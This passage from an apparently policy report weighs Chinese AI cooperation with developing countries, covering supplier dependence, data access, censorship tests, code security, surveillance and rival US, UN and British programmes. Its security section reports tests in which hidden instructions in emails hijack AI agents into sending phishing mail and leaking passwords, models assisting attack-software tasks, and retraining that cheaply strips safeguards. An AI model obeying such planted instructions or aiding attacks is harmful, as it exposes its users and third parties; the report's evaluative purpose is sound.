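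Chinese partners also bring finished projects in fields that matter to poor countries. In Cambodia's Takeo province, farmers use remote controls to add oxygen to their ponds, sensors to check the water and drones to drop feed. Xinhua reports that yearly income from freshwater prawns there rose from about $1,000 a hectare to more than $3,000. It gives no comparison group or equipment costs, which are also missing from the Brazilian figures. Jason Slater, who leads AI innovation at the UN's industrial development agency, told Xinhua that China's open approach had brought many countries real benefits.

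### Dependence on one supplier

American politicians warn most forcefully about dependence on Chinese AI. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese AI models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

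The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" as a way to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. They also note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees investigated American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, so their report is better evidence of Chinese intentions than of what has happened to ministries in Africa. Members of Congress also have an interest in American suppliers' success.

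In July, other analysts told the South China Morning Post that Beijing might soon change its rules on open-weight releases (Shen 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. A ministry could also lose its supplier because of US restrictions. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the Trump administration to put some Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can export to them.

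The helpline could keep using a model the ministry has already downloaded, though that model would slowly fall behind newer ones. The ministry can also prepare to switch. If it owns its Swahili texts and test questions, it can try a different model in a few days. A hospital system built around Huawei's chips and software would be much harder to replace.

Chinese commentators reply that the United States already uses dependence as a weapon. Beijing Cultural Review gives the example of Russia, which lost access to some American software and information services after it invaded Ukraine. The risk of losing access like this is a good reason for a ministry to worry about American suppliers too, but it doesn't make a Chinese supplier safer. Even Yao and colleagues warn that cooperation should not create "new forms of technological dependency". They think buying equipment, getting access to a platform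 or attending a short course is not enough.

### Access to data

If the helpline rents its model from a Chinese company, nurses' questions may go to servers in China. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so the company might be unable to refuse a government request for the questions. African officials have had reason to consider this risk since 2018, when the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for years. China denied the report, and African Union leaders publicly dismissed it.

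Renting from an American company carries a similar legal risk, because a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad. Chinese and American courts and safeguards differ a good deal, but a Tanzanian nurse has little practical protection under either country's law.

Running the model in Tanzania avoids most of the problem. The ministry's engineers would still have to block outgoing connections, because the software around the weights can send data even though the weights can't. Projects that depend on a Chinese cloud service, as MAZU does in most of its user countries, need a contract that limits what data the operator may keep. Governments can still negotiate such terms. At the 2024 Beijing summit, China and African countries agreed to cooperate on data security and on rules for moving data across borders, according to Lingua Sinica.

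### Political bias in the answers

Tests show a clear political slant in several Chinese models, and its strength depends heavily on the language used. In November 2025 CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how many of the Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. The model agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

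The company Interpretic AI published a newer test in October 2026. It put 145 political questions in Chinese to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and a second language model classified each answer as censored or not. The second model classified 98 of the 113 answers to questions on sensitive subjects as censored, or 86.7 percent, according to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Interpretic did not name the second model or say whether a person had checked its classifications.

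The questions came from a study in the journal PNAS Nexus that compared Chinese models with models from elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more questions, gave shorter answers and made more errors. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but where a model came from mattered more than the language.

This matters little for a nurses' helpline, since few medical questions involve Taiwan. A history tutor for schools is more likely to be affected, especially in Malaysia, where many children study in Chinese. None of these tests covered Swahili, but Tanzania's education ministry could translate the 145 questions and have teachers grade the answers, which would take a small team perhaps a week.

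Chinese media make the opposite complaint. Shortly before a G20 meeting in September, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster called leading American models "distorted" and accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). American models surely have slants too, for example on religion or family life, and a ministry should also test for those. But in the PNAS Nexus study, models from outside China refused fewer political questions than Chinese models did.

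### Security flaws

If a ministry lets an AI system read email or change records, an attacker could hijack it by hiding instructions in a message, which the system then follows as if they came from its owner. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reported in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

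A newer Chinese model did much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, testers hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to make the model carry out four harmful tasks. They had 31 publicly known attacks to choose from, and none worked. Custom attacks that an automated system kept improving eventually succeeded, but GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models, though not for as long as the closed American ones.

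Models can also write code with security flaws. The security company Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client. At least one standard attack succeeded against 70 percent of the apps for an American defence contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client.

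Hirundo can't tell whether anyone created this difference deliberately. It tested only one model on one task, chosen because it showed the gap most clearly, and it sells repairs for such models. The result for the neutral client may matter more to a Tanzanian ministry. A third of the apps for that client also leaked private data, so someone should check the code whoever the client is.

Criminals can also use open models to attack others. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten practical tasks in building attack software. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. British and American government testers then examined Kimi K3 together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts,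 and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into.

The House committees cite public reports that someone used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. A ministry that avoids Chinese models would still be exposed to such attacks, because the attacker chooses the model. The ministry could use the same models to look for security holes in its own systems before an attacker does.

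Most of these results come from testers with something to gain. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. GovConExec reports that when CAISI published its 2025 results on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that indecision among department leaders delayed publication of the results for months. CAISI's criticisms are more believable, however, because it has also published findings that favour Chinese models, including DeepSeek's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

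### What local hosting and retraining can fix

Local hosting protects the ministry's data and its access to the model, and it also removes any extra filter on the supplier's servers. In 2025, the research project SpeechMap found signs of such a filter in Alibaba's paid Qwen service, which returned many errors on political questions.

Running a model on a ministry's own servers doesn't change the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so a ministry's free copy would have the same weaknesses CAISI found. The ministry also takes over work that a commercial supplier would otherwise do, such as the access controls, logging, monitoring and security tests that eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions. A health ministry with two engineers may be safer with a well-run rented service if the contract protects its data.

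Retraining can remove much of the political censorship. After Interpretic edited its copy of Qwen, the share of censored answers fell from 86.7 to 3.5 percent. After Hirundo retrained Qwen3-Coder, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4.0 percent on Hirundo's own questions. The three differences in code security also became too small to distinguish from chance, although one comparison between an American contractor and a neutral client still showed a gap.

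As of 1 November, no outsider had repeated either experiment. Interpretic cautions that an uncensored answer can still be wrong. Retraining works best on problems engineers already know how to measure, so a flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances could remain. The same methods can remove useful safeguards, and the House committees estimate that doing so would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

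### Surveillance systems

Some Chinese companies sell governments cameras, face recognition and the control rooms that connect them. In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32. Ecuador bought a Chinese-built camera network for its emergency services, and the New York Times reported that the footage also went to the country's domestic intelligence agency.

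Defenders of the sales reply that the buyers are sovereign governments with real crime problems, and that suppliers elsewhere sell similar equipment. The African Digital Rights Network, a group of researchers and activists, worked on a 2023 study of five African countries that found suppliers in the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union as well as China. That weakens the claim that the problem is specifically Chinese, but it does not make the surveillance less harmful to the opposition politicians it targets.

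The reports of the October white paper mention no surveillance products. A health ministry could still aid surveillance by accident, because a helpline collects names, voices and illnesses that the police might want. Hosting the data locally doesn't protect it from the country's own security services, which can easily reach the servers. Only domestic law, and a ministry that deletes data it doesn't need, can prevent this use of the data.

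### What partner countries say

Leaders in partner countries mostly talk about control over technology and seldom about choosing between China and the United States. Yao and colleagues note that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has repeatedly criticised large technology companies' hold on AI, and Brazil plans to invest 23 billion reais of its own over four years. In 2024, African governments joined China in opposing technological monopolies. At the G20 in 2025, countries including South Africa, Brazil and India pressed for data rules, ethical guidelines and digital infrastructure that everyone can use, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

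South-East Asian governments seem particularly interested in business. Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, called AI "the next chapter" in cooperation with China. Lingua Sinica points out that Xinhua printed the remark without independent comment on what Indonesia had agreed to. Malaysian officials describe their AI platform as sovereign although it uses Chinese models. They mainly use the word to refer to who runs the system and holds the data. Sovereignty in this sense would not help them if the supply of Chinese chips stopped.

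Kazakhstan wants a larger role in the SCO region. Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev proposed a network of AI schools under WAICO and a joint year of AI projects with China in 2027.

Specialists tend to be more demanding than ministers. Lisinge, the UN official, wants data centres in Africa, and Ndiaye, the Senegalese researcher, wants better negotiators. Many of the friendliest comments came through Chinese state media or at events China organised, where a minister hoping for a project is unlikely to complain. Evaluations by local universities and auditors would be more useful, but few are public.

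### What the United States, the UN and Britain offer

| | China's cooperation | US export programme | UN Dialogue and panel | Manchester Compact (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a country gets | Free models, short courses, farming, health and weather projects | Packages of chips, models, data tools, security and applications | A forum and scientific reports | Safety standards and help with testing |
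| Terms | Gifts, free licences and ordinary sales | Commercial sales with government backing | Free, with no binding duties | Not yet negotiated |
| Safety conditions | Broad principles and a voluntary framework | Cybersecurity in full packages; export controls | None that bind anyone | Human control, incident reports, independent checks |
| Open to | Mainly developing countries | "Trusted partners" | All UN members | G20 first; British testers offer help to other countries |

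**The American programme** is a sales effort. President Trump ordered it in July 2025, and a full package includes chips and servers, models, data systems and cloud services, according to the law firm Steptoe. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026 (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms such as Microsoft and IBM. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI (Super Intelligence) Exports Program.

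American diplomats and trade officials will present the packages to foreign buyers, but being chosen doesn't give a group any contracts (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026). The groups also get priority when officials review their exports (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). That could matter a great deal in Brazil or Indonesia, where buyers of advanced chips now often need a supplier with an American licence.

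A complete package would be far more than one helpline needs. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply with a particular foreign deal and supply only the parts it requires, which suits a small ministry better. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, the programme would do little for countries too poor to interest those companies.

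**The UN** has the widest membership but provides the least equipment. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. Their summary calls for developing countries to gain the ability to build and govern AI as well as use it, which is close to what Chinese officials say. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

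A scientific panel of 40 experts informs the Dialogue. Its members serve as individuals and do not represent governments or companies, according to the United Nations. IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, reports that they warned in their preliminary report that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI. A ministry could use the panel's work to check a supplier's claims about risk. However, the panel does not supply servers, and the Dialogue has no power to compel developers to act. It is unlikely to gain that power soon, because the US government has rejected centralised international control of AI.

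**Britain's proposal** deals most directly with the dangers of advanced systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. Its four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Quick reporting to governments and the public could give Kenya or Brazil the warnings that the US and China do not promise them through their incident channel.

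Burnham has also offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Kimi K3 with the Americans. That help may be more useful than the compact to a ministry choosing a model. But the offer covers the safety of the most advanced models, and the announcement does not mention ordinary systems such as a helpline.

The compact will be hard to agree. In September the G20, including China and Russia, backed an American text on AI and prosperity that favours light regulation. Burnham now has to persuade the same governments to accept independent checks. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa are in the G20 and can shape the compact directly. Tanzania can do so only indirectly, through the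 African Union, and Laos is not a G20 member.

### A bid for influence, or help that others did not offer?

There is good evidence that China wants influence. The House committees cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and government courses present China's standards and way of governing alongside engineering. The American programme has a similar aim. In an International Trade Administration statement, Commerce official William Kimmitt said it should help ensure the world's AI infrastructure rests on "American technology, standards, and values".

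China is also trying to fill a real gap. Africa still has very few data centres, and the United States stayed away from the 2025 G20 summit, where AI and development were on the agenda. Yao and colleagues argue that China is turning AI from something a few companies control into a tool more countries can use. Their claim is strongest for downloadable models, where Chinese developers give away some of the best available, and weaker for training. Others are trying to fill the gap too. Canada pays for African researchers' computing time, and Google's charitable arm pays for university courses.

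A government can want influence and still provide something useful. China's choices when the two conflict would be better evidence of its motives than its speeches. Researchers could start by looking at which countries get help. MAZU should go first to countries with deadly floods and poor forecasts if China mainly wants to meet needs, or to countries that vote with China at the UN if influence matters more. An earlier study of Chinese finance in Africa, by Axel Dreher and colleagues, found that grants and other aid followed foreign policy quite closely. Nobody appears to have done a similar study of AI projects, which would require a full list of them with dates and costs.

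Xi promised the 5,000 training places to developing countries in general. Paraguay and Eswatini would make a good test of whether need matters more than diplomatic ties in allocating them, because both have recognised Taiwan instead of the government in Beijing. If Paraguayan engineers could apply on the same terms as Bolivian ones, that would be strong evidence that need matters more.

It would also help to know what happens when a partner disagrees with China or buys from someone else. A Malaysian ministry might replace Z.ai's model with an American one, or a Kenyan minister might criticise China at WAICO. If the courses and repairs continued, the influence would be fairly harmless, but if they stopped, other partners would learn that the help came with conditions. Contracts could show some of this in advance, since a supplier that lets a ministry take its data and leave has given up much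 of its influence over that ministry.

Researchers could compare countries that had several offers with countries that had only China's. If ministries with other offers still chose the Chinese project, it probably met a need better than the alternatives did. If ministries chose Chinese projects only when they had no other offer, a rival programme that reached poorer countries would change their choices.
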